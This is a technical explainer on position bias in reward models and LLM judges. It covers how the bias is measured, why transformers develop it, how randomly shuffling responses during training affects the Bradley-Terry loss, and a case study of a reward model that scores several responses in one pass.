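# Position bias in reward models and random shuffling of responses during training

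## Reward models that read several responses, and how position bias is measured

A reward model is trained on preference judgments to score or compare a language model's responses. Annotators read a prompt with two or more responses and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict their preferences among responses that nobody has rated. Developers use its output to select the best of several responses, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where another model (the policy) is trained to produce responses that score well. The policy can therefore learn systematic errors in the scores.

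Position bias is an error in which a reward model's score or verdict depends on where a response appears in the input, even though the response's content stays the same. It can occur only in models that take more than one response at a time, and many reward models take only one.

### Types of reward model and the Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula that goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. The model gives each response a number r. The difference between the two numbers then yields the probability that annotators prefer one response to the other, by way of the function sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that annotators actually made:

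loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to both has no effect, but adding one only to whichever response comes first would change the loss a good deal.

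The order of responses cannot affect a classic single-response reward model, which reads the prompt and one response and returns one number. It scores a pair in two separate passes, neither of which includes the other response. Order also cannot affect a model that reads one response and writes out a grade in words.

A multi-response reward model reads two or more responses in one input. A pairwise model reads two, while an N-way model reads N and returns N scores, a ranking or a single winner. Developers can train an N-way model on labels of the best response with the loss −log(e^(r_best) / Σ e^(r_j)), which for two responses is the Bradley-Terry loss. Each score is a function of the prompt, all the responses and their order. Order can also affect generative reward models, which write their verdict as text and often reason in writing first, whenever the prompt holds several responses. The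 output format doesn't determine whether order can have an effect, though it may well change the size of that effect.

Comparing responses side by side exposes a model to position bias, but it has advantages over grading them separately. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, noted that grading one answer at a time may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute grades probably fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. They also noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight responses make 28 pairs, which take 56 calls to judge in both orders. An N-way model needs only one call for all eight, but they have 40,320 possible orders, too many to check in practice.

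### Four measures and an example

The usual measures rest on one small experiment: show the model a pair, exchange the two responses, and show it again.

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the model's choice changes when only the order of the responses changes. Measuring it doesn't require labels showing which response is better. It has several names in the literature, and *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists "conflict rate", as well as "position consistency" for its complement. Both-order accuracy is stricter and does require labels, because it counts a pair only if the model picks the better response in both orders. A model that picks at random has a flip rate of 50% and a both-order accuracy of 25%. A model that always picks the first response has a flip rate of 100% and a both-order accuracy of zero, even though its ordinary accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 50%.

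The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy when the better response comes first minus its accuracy when the better response comes second. It has to be calculated from the position of the better response, not by comparing the dataset's original order with the reversed order. If the better response comes first in half of the pairs, a model that always picks the first response gets 50% in both orders, so that comparison shows no gap. Results are also misleading if the better response always comes first, because a judge that always answered "A" would get every pair right. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that the standard loader for generative evaluation in RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses, puts every chosen response first. They randomized the positions instead.

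The last measure is the share of verdicts, across both orders, that favor the first position. A model with no position bias scores 50%, but a model with strong position bias can also score 50%.

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs of responses twice, with the better response first in the forward order and second in the reverse order. It is right in both orders on 50 pairs, only in the forward order on 20, only in the reverse order on 20, and in neither on 10. The table compares this model with another that is also right in both orders on 50 pairs and wrong in both on 10, but is right only in the forward order on the other 40.

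| Measure | 20 forward only, 20 reverse only | 40 forward only, 0 reverse only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, forward order | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy, reverse order | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 points | 40 points |
| Share of verdicts for the first position | 50% | 70% |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
| Both-order accuracy | 50% | 50% |

The two models are equally unreliable, but the accuracy gap reveals the problem in only one of them. When a model is right on a pair only in the forward order, it picked the first slot both times, and when it is right only in the reverse order, it picked the second slot both times. With 20 pairs of each kind, the two errors cancel in every average, but they still affect 40 of the 100 pairs. An accuracy of 70% in each order is compatible with any flip rate from 0 to 60%.

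When choices are forced and every pair is shown in both orders, the share of first-position verdicts always equals one half plus half the gap, so reporting it alongside the gap adds no information. Both measure the model's average lean towards one slot. Only the flip rate and both-order accuracy give information about how often order decides the outcome.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of preferences about where an advertisement should stand in a chatbot's answer, fitted a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for presentation order. Without its allowance for ties, the probability that the response shown first wins is sigmoid(r_first − r_second + δ), where r is a response's score and δ is the same for every pair. Suppose δ is positive and the model always picks the more probable response. Whichever response is shown first then wins if the two scores differ by less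 than δ, and the better response wins in both orders if they differ by more. The formula fits a model that consistently favors one position, and subtracting δ from the first response's score would correct that bias. In a model with 20 flips in each direction, the effect of order changes from pair to pair and averages out near zero, so the formula does not fit and there is no constant to subtract.

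For judges that return scores rather than choices, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the absolute and squared differences between the judgments from the two orders. The squared difference gives more weight to large swings. In their pairwise tests, judges that answered without written reasoning always had the lower squared difference, even when their absolute difference was higher, which suggests that written reasoning produced large swings more often.

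### Separating order from noise

Language models usually sample their output at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A verdict that flips when the responses are swapped may therefore have flipped by chance. If a judge ignores order and picks the better response with probability 0.9 on every call, two calls disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. An evaluator who ran each order once would report that as the flip rate, even though the judge has no position bias.

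Running the same order more than once shows how often the verdict changes even when the order doesn't. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measure this as repetition stability. For each prompt, they calculate the share of runs that gave the most frequent answer, then average the shares over prompts. A value of 1 means that all runs of each prompt gave the same answer. They ran each sampled prompt three times at temperature 1, so the answers could vary between runs.

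Their figures give a rough upper limit on how much of a judge's inconsistency between orders is noise. Three runs in the same order either agree or split two to one, and in a split two of the three pairs of runs disagree. (With a tie option all three can differ, which only lowers the estimate.) The rate at which two such runs disagree is therefore at most twice the gap between repetition stability and 1. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4o had a repetition stability of 1.00 and gave the same winner in both orders for 76% of pairs, so order accounts for practically all of its 24% inconsistency. Noise explains at most 6 of GPT-4's 18 points of inconsistency and at most 20 of o1-mini's 24. Shi and colleagues concluded that position bias in capable judges is not random variation, and their results support this for most of their judges, but o1-mini looks like an exception. These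 limits are approximate because the repeats covered only a small sample of the prompts.

Stability does not show that a judge is unbiased, because a judge that always picks the first slot is perfectly stable. "Flip rate" also has more than one meaning. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a flip rate of 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, defined as the share of 50 repeated trials that departed from the majority verdict, with the order drawn at random each time. This figure combines noise with the effect of order, so it is not comparable to a flip rate measured by swapping the responses.

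### How often prompted judges change their verdict

Most published measurements of position bias are of prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to compare two answers. They do the same job as a generative reward model, and developers use them to provide rewards, but they were not trained on preference pairs for that purpose. Their flip rates show how large position bias can be before any training to reduce it, but are not estimates for trained reward models.

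Zheng and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. They had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first slot. Claude-v1 chose the first slot both times on 75.0% of pairs and the second slot both times on none. When they renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and it favoured the second slot instead, so part of its apparent position bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A". These models are long obsolete, and the test was hard by design, as even people could not distinguish some of the answer pairs.

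Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software design tasks. On MT-Bench, the share of pairs for which a judge picked the same winner in both orders ranged from 57% for Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. A judge's consistency on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its consistency on the other. Claude-3-Haiku fell to 23% on DevBench, where it strongly favored the second slot. GPT-4's bias also changed, from almost neutral on MT-Bench to favoring the first slot on DevBench, so no fixed correction would have worked for it on both.

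Four of the judges also received lists of three candidates, rotated so that each candidate appeared once in every position. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time, compared with 76% in both orders for pairs, while GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from 70% for pairs to 34% for lists. Some of the drop is expected because it is harder to pick the same winner in three orders than in two. A judge choosing at random with no ties would do so for half the pairs but only one in nine lists.

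Besides the identity of the judge, the quality gap between the answers predicted consistency well. Shi and colleagues measured this gap by how far a candidate model's win rate was from an even split, and found that judges were least consistent when the win rate was close to even. The finding is plausible, but it partly follows from how they measured the gap. They counted an inconsistent pair of verdicts as a tie, and ties pull the win rate towards even, so a batch with many inconsistent pairs cannot show a large quality gap even if the answers differed greatly in quality.

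*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it fixed the difficulty in advance. For each of 650 questions, it collected six answers from models of very different ability and a harder set of six that all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash. A separate reward model confirmed that the answers in the hard set were closer in quality. Every judge was less consistent on the hard set, with roughly 200% more inconsistency, and even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro failed to hold the same preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. In a smaller check on 1,120 pairs, the verdict failed to reverse properly after the answers were swapped in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. The judges could declare ties, so a change from a win to a tie counts as inconsistent,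 and the measure also includes sampling noise. Still, the hard set is the one that matters for reward models, because the candidates in reinforcement learning typically come from a single policy and tend to be close in quality.

Norman and colleagues tested newer models in March and April 2026, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning switched off or cut short for most of the models that have it. Across the 17 judges that they ran repeatedly, the mean flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of harder items with objectively correct answers. A selection:

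| Judge | Lean on MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.889 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

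The lean is how far the share of first-position wins is from one half, and test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs, with a maximum of 1. As in the worked example, GPT-5.4-mini and Minimax M2.7 barely lean to either side but change their verdict on 14 to 18% of MT-Bench pairs. They also have the lowest test-retest reliability of all 17 judges, so some of those flips are probably noise. Qwen 3 8B is almost perfectly repeatable but strongly biased. The lean column calls for some caution because several rows exceed half the flip rate, which is the maximum possible lean with forced choices. MT-Bench allows ties, and if they are counted in the denominator, they can push the share of first-position wins below one half even without bias.

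The two best judges tested by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had flip rates of 2 to 4%. Ai and colleagues tested the same two models along with GPT-5.4, Grok-4.1, Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Large-3. Each pair consisted of the same answer with the same advertisement inserted at different points, and the judges could declare a tie. The most stable of the eight judges still failed the swap test on 24.36% of comparisons, and the average was 31.40%. The two studies used different prompts and questions, so their figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to show that a flip rate depends on the pairs as well as the judge. A low rate on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence about what the same model will do with eight near-identical samples from one policy.

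## Why order affects the score and what shuffling changes

A multi-response reward model can acquire position bias from its architecture, its base language model, and its training data. Shuffling changes only the training data, so it can remove bias from the other two sources only if training on balanced data teaches the model to compensate for it. How well the model learns to compensate depends on how heavily the training loss penalises any remaining bias. A bias small enough to incur little penalty can still determine which of two responses with similar scores ranks higher.

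### Causal attention and position encoding

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which operations in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, give different results when blocks of text are reordered. Only causal attention and position encoding depend on order. The other operations treat a token the same way wherever it appears.

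Attention is the step in which a token collects information from other tokens. Causal attention limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. If a prompt contains response A followed by response B, the model's representation of B can include information from A, but its representation of A cannot include information from B. Swapping the responses reverses their roles. This asymmetry does not by itself determine which response benefits.

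Position encoding gives the attention step information about where tokens are in the sequence. The most popular form, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position. As a result, how strongly two tokens match depends on the distance between them, and the match tends to weaken as the distance grows.

To tell the two effects apart, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document stood. They compared normal attention with a version that blocked attention between documents but kept RoPE. Causal attention generally favoured distant text, near the start of the prompt, while RoPE generally favoured text near the end. They offer this as a hypothesis. If it holds for a pair of responses, the two operations pull in opposite directions, and the net bias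 could go either way. (Their remedy, PINE, modifies both operations without any training.)

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the bias towards the start of the input by counting routes in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Information from an early token can reach the last token directly or through any token in between, and each extra layer adds routes. With three input tokens and two layers, three routes lead to the last token from the first, two from the middle one and one from the last token itself. With three layers, the counts are six, three and one. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network made only of causal attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as depth grows.

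*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that real models do not go that far, because they also have residual connections, which carry each token's own state forward to the next layer. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculated the combined effect for a network with random weights and found that the start of the input has a strong influence, the middle has little, and influence spikes at the very last token. Measurements on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model closely matched the calculation, with or without RoPE, and the pretrained version kept the same overall shape. This bias towards the ends of the input therefore exists before training, and RoPE does not cause it in an untrained network. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token can affect the output, not how accurate the output is, and does not claim that training cannot overcome the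 bias.

Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label, and a final query. The networks had to return the label of the item that matched the query. The matching item was equally likely to be in any of the eight places, which is the balance that shuffling produces. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 128 sequences each. In the test, they put identical items in two places, counted the label of only one as correct, and measured how accuracy changed when the correct place moved from one to the other.

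Even with balanced training data, the networks favoured earlier positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. RoPE reduced this bias but did not remove it. However, the networks were very small and the test was severe. It used classes of items that were absent from training, and when two items are identical, even a tiny preference for one position decides the answer. A comparable test for a reward model would compare a response with a copy of itself.

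### Inherited habits and skewed training data

Developers usually build a reward model on an existing language model, which brings its own position biases. *Position-Aware Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning Approach for Reducing Positional Bias in LLMs* (2024) tested two such language models, both based on Meta's Llama models, on a recommendation task with the correct answer at different positions in a list. Vicuna-13b favoured the first position, and LongChat-13b favoured a position around the eleventh. Causal attention works the same way in both models, so it cannot account for the difference.

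Yagubyan found a similar contrast between two prompted judges from one developer. The response shown first won the majority of repeated trials on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini but on only 17 with GPT-4.1-mini, which is within the range of chance. Some biases depend on labels rather than positions, like the preference for the name "Assistant A" that Zheng and colleagues found in Claude-v1. Fine-tuning a model to judge doesn't necessarily remove these biases, and *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a preference for the first answer in language models fine-tuned as judges.

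Training data can also create a bias that the base model never had. The clearest demonstration comes from question answering. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) used SQuAD, a dataset in which a model must mark the words of a passage that answer a question. They trained three models on only the 28,263 of its 87,599 training examples whose answer lies in the first sentence, then tested them on ordinary questions. For comparison, they trained the same models on a random sample of equal size. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer.

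| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| Answer always in the first sentence | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| The same examples, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

BERT, trained on the skewed set, scored 85.81 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 on all others. It had learned to find answers by their position instead of their content. BERT has no causal mask, so this failure came from the data, and position encoding let the model tell one place from another.

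Shuffling the sentences recovered most of the loss but left each model 2 to 5 points below its counterpart trained on the random sample. Part of that gap probably arose because the shuffled passages no longer read as connected text. Reordering responses to the same prompt doesn't cause this problem, since they are independent of one another. Ko and colleagues also tried varying BERT's position numbers without moving the sentences, but this raised its score only to 50.49 because the first sentence still had the lowest numbers.

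They preferred a different remedy. During training, they added a separate term for how likely each sentence was to contain the answer, so that the model didn't need to learn this itself, and they dropped the term at test time. The best version brought BERT to 81.64, about the same as shuffling.

It is easy to make the same mistake with preference data, because datasets commonly store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. A developer who pastes them into a prompt in that order gives the model the equivalent of Ko and colleagues' skewed set, where the right answer is always in the same place.

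### The shuffling procedure

For each training sample, random shuffling takes four steps:

1. Draw an order. Each possible order of the responses has the same probability, and the draw is independent for every sample.
2. Rearrange the responses in the prompt. Slot names such as "Response A" stay with the slots and do not travel with the texts.
3. Move the label, so that it still points to the response that annotators preferred. If the data contain a score or rank for every response, these move too.
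4. Compute the loss on the rearranged sample and update the model.

Suppose a sample holds responses w, x, y and z, and annotators preferred y, so the label is slot 3. If shuffling gives the order x, z, w, y, the label becomes slot 4. Shuffling without updating the label would be worse than not shuffling at all. In a dataset of pairs with the better response first, every label would remain slot 1 even when the worse response had moved there, and the model would learn to pick slot 1 regardless of content. For a generative reward model, the label includes any written reasoning in the training data, so phrases such as "the first response" must be updated too.

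A developer can shuffle once while preparing the dataset or draw a new order on every pass through it. Drawing a new order each time can show the model more orders of the same sample, but not necessarily all of them. Over three passes, a given pair has a one-in-four chance of appearing in the same order every time. Training on both orders of every pair removes that chance but doubles the number of training examples.

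Randomizing the order only when the finished model is in use, rather than during training, stops any one candidate from benefiting systematically, but the model remains as biased as before and the bias turns into noise. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings from language-model judges, calculates how much this can distort estimates of a judge's sensitivity to quality. An analysis that ignored position estimated the sensitivity at 1 when the position effect was zero but at only 0.08 when the effect was 4, although the judge's actual sensitivity was the same. When the analysis included position, the estimate stayed at 1.

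### The loss with and without shuffling

To see how shuffling affects the training loss, let b be the first-position bonus, which is the fixed order term δ in Ai and colleagues' model. Let g be the quality margin, the better response's score minus the other's when position has no effect. With the bonus included, this difference is g + b if the better response comes first and g − b if it comes second.

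*DIAL* (2026), a method for removing position effects from judges' rankings, traces the order term to work on paired comparisons by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) calls it "home advantage", a term from sports. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate quality from position in judges' verdicts. All three papers analyse the verdicts of existing judges. The calculation below applies the formula to the training loss and is original, not a published result.

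If the better response always comes first, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(g + b)

The loss falls in exactly the same way as g or b grows. Training therefore pushes equally on both, although the model must recognise quality to raise g and only the slot to raise b. The loss has no minimum in b, so nothing stops the bonus from growing. Zhang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in evaluation, where verdicts from one order give only the sum of preference and bias, and separating them requires verdicts from both orders.

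Under shuffling, each order occurs half the time, and the expected loss is

loss = ½ [−log sigmoid(g + b) − log sigmoid(g − b)]

Changing the sign of b swaps the two terms, so the curve is symmetric around b = 0. Each term is convex, meaning its curve bends upwards everywhere, and their mean is therefore convex too. A convex curve that is symmetric around zero has its lowest point there, so shuffling makes zero the best value of the bonus, whatever the margin. The table gives the loss for a pair with a margin of 1.

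| First-position bonus b | Loss, better response always first | Loss, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.317 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.338 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.681 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 1.073 |

Under shuffling, large bonuses raise the loss substantially. A bonus of 3 nearly eliminates the loss when the better response always comes first, but more than triples it when the order is random. Small bonuses raise the loss very little because the curve is almost flat near its lowest point. A leftover bonus of 0.2 adds only 0.004 to the loss, but it still makes the weaker response score higher whenever that response comes first and the pair's margin is below 0.2.

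The share of verdicts that a position bonus flips depends on the score margins between the paired responses. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2, a bonus of 0.2 gives a flip rate of 10%. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, as they might be for several samples from one policy, the same bonus gives a flip rate of 40%. The formula therefore fits the measurements by Feng and colleagues, who found more inconsistency on close pairs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes this pattern.

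The flat curve also weakens the training signal for removing the bonus. At a margin of 1 and a bonus of 0.2, the shuffled loss falls about seven times as fast when the margin rises as when the bonus shrinks. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, will mostly improve the model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones and will shrink the bonus slowly. A developer who stops training when the loss levels off could easily stop before the bonus is gone.

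Easy pairs correct the bias least. A bonus of 1 adds 0.120 to the shuffled loss at a margin of 0 and 0.097 at a margin of 1, but only 0.010 at a margin of 4, where the model gets the pair right in either order. A training set of mostly easy pairs can therefore leave a sizeable bonus in place, which then causes errors on the close pairs that a policy generates later.

The balance also has to be fairly exact. If the better response comes first in 60% of pairs instead of 50%, the loss at a margin of 1 is lowest with a bonus of about 0.28. At 90%, the best bonus is about 1.6. Training therefore still favors a position bias when shuffling is partial or covers only some of a dataset's sources.

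### What the theory guarantees, and what it requires

The argument also holds when the bonus varies or there are more than two responses. In *Janossy Pooling*, Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018) analysed the general procedure for networks that read a set of items as a sequence. Averaging such a network's output over all orders of the items gives a function that does not depend on their order. Any order-invariant function can be written as such an average, as *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) notes, so averaging does not limit which order-invariant functions a model can express.

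Training on one random order at a time minimises the mean of the losses over all orders. For a convex loss, this mean is never lower than the loss of the averaged output, by Jensen's inequality. In the table above, for example, a margin of 1 and a bonus of 1 give a score difference of 2 in one order and 0 in the other. The mean of the two losses is 0.410, while the loss at the mean difference of 1 is 0.313.

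Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding result for data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the data. If the loss is convex, averaging a model's outputs over the transformations never raises the expected loss. This applies to the Bradley-Terry and N-way losses, which are both convex in the scores. The average for a response must be taken over that response's scores in every slot, not over the scores of the different responses that occupied slot 1.

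If training reaches the lowest possible expected loss, the differences between a model's scores don't depend on the order of the responses. If they did, averaging them across orders would lower the loss. This conclusion is exact, but a real reward model meets its conditions only in part.

The model must be able to represent the averaged scores. Murphy and colleagues express this by requiring that the available functions include order-invariant ones. Causal attention doesn't prevent this for a pair, because the second response's score can take both responses into account. With three or more responses, it can prevent this, depending on where in the input the model produces each score.

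Training must also reach the minimum, which requires enough data and enough steps. Murphy and colleagues note that the network remains sensitive to order after any finite number of steps. Lyle and colleagues write that the aim of augmentation is "to minimize a symmetrized risk, not to find a symmetric function." They proved that augmentation yields exact invariance for linear models with a strictly convex loss. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where a loss that is convex in the scores need not be convex in the weights. A later work on the same theory, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), predicts that networks trained with augmentation will show "low but nonzero" variation across transformed copies of an input.

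On simple tasks, training on shuffled inputs can leave a model with very little sensitivity to order. Murphy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 100,000 sequences of five or ten integers, in random order, to compute quantities such as the range or the number of distinct values. They compared answers from a single random order with answers averaged over 20 orders, and accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. On the hardest task, computing the variance, averaging reduced the error from 1.43 to 1.20 in one version of the network and from 0.42 to 0.40 in another, differences no larger than the variation between training runs. Averaging should have helped more if the networks still depended heavily on order. These tasks have exact answers, though, so they don't show how order affects the scoring of two responses that annotators could barely tell apart.

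Finally, the inputs in use must resemble the inputs in training. Lyle and colleagues trained one network on images of handwritten digits and another on images of clothing, each rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much the outputs varied between rotations of the same image. With training, the outputs of both networks varied less on new images of the kind they had trained on. But as the digit network's outputs varied less on digits, they varied more on clothing, so it had not learned to ignore rotation in general. Averaging the outputs over the four rotations at test time removes the variation for any image.

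The same kind of shift occurs in a reward model's inputs when the policy starts to write longer responses than those in the preference data, or when developers change the prompt template or the number of candidates. Balanced training does not guarantee order invariance on those inputs, so a flip rate measured on held-out preference pairs may underestimate how often the model's preference flips on them.

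### Bonuses that vary by prompt, and the number of orders

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the first response's score on coding prompts and subtracts 0.5 on requests for advice, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. These adjustments average to zero, so the accuracy gap may not reveal the bias, but swapping the order still changes which response scores higher in every pair with a margin below 0.5.

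The shuffled loss does penalise this. It depends on the size of the bonus, not its sign, so each kind of prompt adds about 0.025 at a margin of 1, and the two amounts do not cancel. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* expresses the general point in terms of variance.

That 2019 work splits the variance of a model's output into the variance of the output averaged over orders and the average variance between orders of the same input. For a pair, the second part is the square of the bonus. Bonuses of 0.5 and −0.5 therefore contribute 0.25 each instead of cancelling.

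Such a bonus can still survive training because no single correction removes it. Lowering the first-position bonus on all prompts would help on the coding prompts and hurt equally on the requests for advice, so training creates no net push toward any shared adjustment. The model has to learn a separate correction for each kind of prompt, using only the samples of that kind and the weak training signal described above.

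Random shuffling still leaves chance imbalances in order. Among 1,000 randomly ordered pairs, the share with the better response first typically strays from one half by about 1.6 percentage points, which at a margin of 1 would justify a position bonus of only 0.04. Among 20 pairs, it typically strays by 11 points, enough to justify a bonus of about 0.3 if the model is flexible enough to treat those pairs as a group. Shuffling therefore balances a dataset as a whole far better than it balances the rare kinds of prompt within it. Training on both orders balances every pair exactly, but the model may still show position bias on kinds of prompt missing from the data.

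Yagubyan's results show that the bias can be very uneven across prompts, at least in prompted judges that had no such training. For each of the two judges, 24 of the 29 questions showed a statistically significant position effect when tested individually, even though GPT-4.1-mini's overall lean was not significant. Ties may account for some of these cases, since questions with mostly tied verdicts are counted among those the first response did not win.

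Two responses can be ordered in 2 ways, four in 24 and seven in 5,040. If training makes three passes over a dataset and reshuffles the responses each time, the model trains on at most 3 of the 5,040 orders of a seven-response sample. Training can remove a fixed score bonus for each position without covering every order, because every sample in the dataset provides evidence about the same seven positions. Effects that depend on which response precedes which are harder to remove, because each combination occurs rarely.

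As Wang and colleagues point out, the same growth in the number of orders limits the use of the exact remedy, which is to average scores over all orders at inference. A pair takes two calls instead of one, but seven responses would take 5,040. Rotating the list, as Shi and colleagues did with three candidates, would take only seven calls but does not balance the order within pairs. Across the four rotations of w, x, y, z, response w comes before x three times and after it only once. With causal attention, where a response can draw only on those before it, this imbalance can affect the scores even though every response appears in each position equally often.

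## A multi-response reward model trained with shuffled responses

In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that scores all the responses to a prompt in one pass through the network. They shuffled the responses during training, and they report the model's accuracy, speed and use in training a policy, but not its flip rate. Because the model uses causal attention, it cannot both compare three or more responses and give them scores that don't depend on order, and shuffling cannot remove this limit.

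### How the model scores a list of responses

The input begins with the prompt, which may include an image or a video. The responses follow, with a separator token between them. The network processes this sequence once and produces a hidden state, a vector of 2,560 numbers, at every token. For each response, a small two-layer network called the value head turns the hidden state at the response's last token into a score.

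Yang and colleagues chose the last token because, under causal attention, it is the only token that can attend to the whole response. In their tests, averaging the hidden states over the whole response gave a mean accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 64.8% for the last token. The model is trained with the N-way loss, which uses only the label of the best response and ignores how annotators ranked the rest. The Plackett-Luce loss, which uses the full ranking, gave a slightly lower accuracy of 63.8%.

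Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the main model from Molmo2-4B, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They also built a version on Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained the main model for three passes (epochs) over 436,435 samples from ten preference datasets. About 35% of the samples have more than two responses.

### Comparison with single-response scoring

To find out whether scoring responses together helps, Yang and colleagues trained multi-response and single-response versions of both models on a subset of 73,000 samples. They tested these versions on six benchmarks, two of which they created. MR²Bench-Image has 240 prompts with human rankings of responses from eight models. MR²Bench-Video has 495 questions, with rankings derived from about 94,000 pairwise judgments of responses from 19 models. In both, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing scores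 25%. The other four benchmarks use pairs of responses.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, multi-response | Molmo2-4B, single-response | Qwen3-VL-4B, multi-response | Qwen3-VL-4B, single-response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (image pairs) | 62.1% | 57.7% | 63.6% | 67.4% |
| Multimodal RewardBench (image pairs) | 73.8% | 61.9% | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (image pairs) | 88.8% | 64.7% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
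| VideoRewardBench (video pairs) | 64.3% | 60.8% | 64.9% | 58.1% |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1% | 37.6% | 47.5% | 40.6% |
| Average | 64.8% | 54.0% | 65.1% | 63.0% |

With Molmo2-4B as the base model, multi-response scoring did better on every benchmark. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it did 2 to 4 points worse on the three benchmarks of image pairs and 7 to 9 points better on the other three. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on the base model.

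Some of these gaps may be less reliable than they look. On MR²Bench-Image, changing only the activation function in the value head moved the Molmo2-4B model's accuracy between 42.5% and 52.5%, a range nearly as wide as the 11.3-point gap between multi-response and single-response scoring. The Qwen3-VL-4B comparison may also not be fully matched. On five of the six benchmarks, its multi-response scores are identical to those of the Qwen3-VL-4B model in the main results, and Yang and colleagues don't state that they trained that model on the subset.

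The comparison also varies the training loss, since the multi-response models used the N-way loss and the single-response models used the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss. A developer could train a single-response model with the N-way loss too, by scoring each response in its own pass and combining the scores. Without that control, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from processing the responses together.

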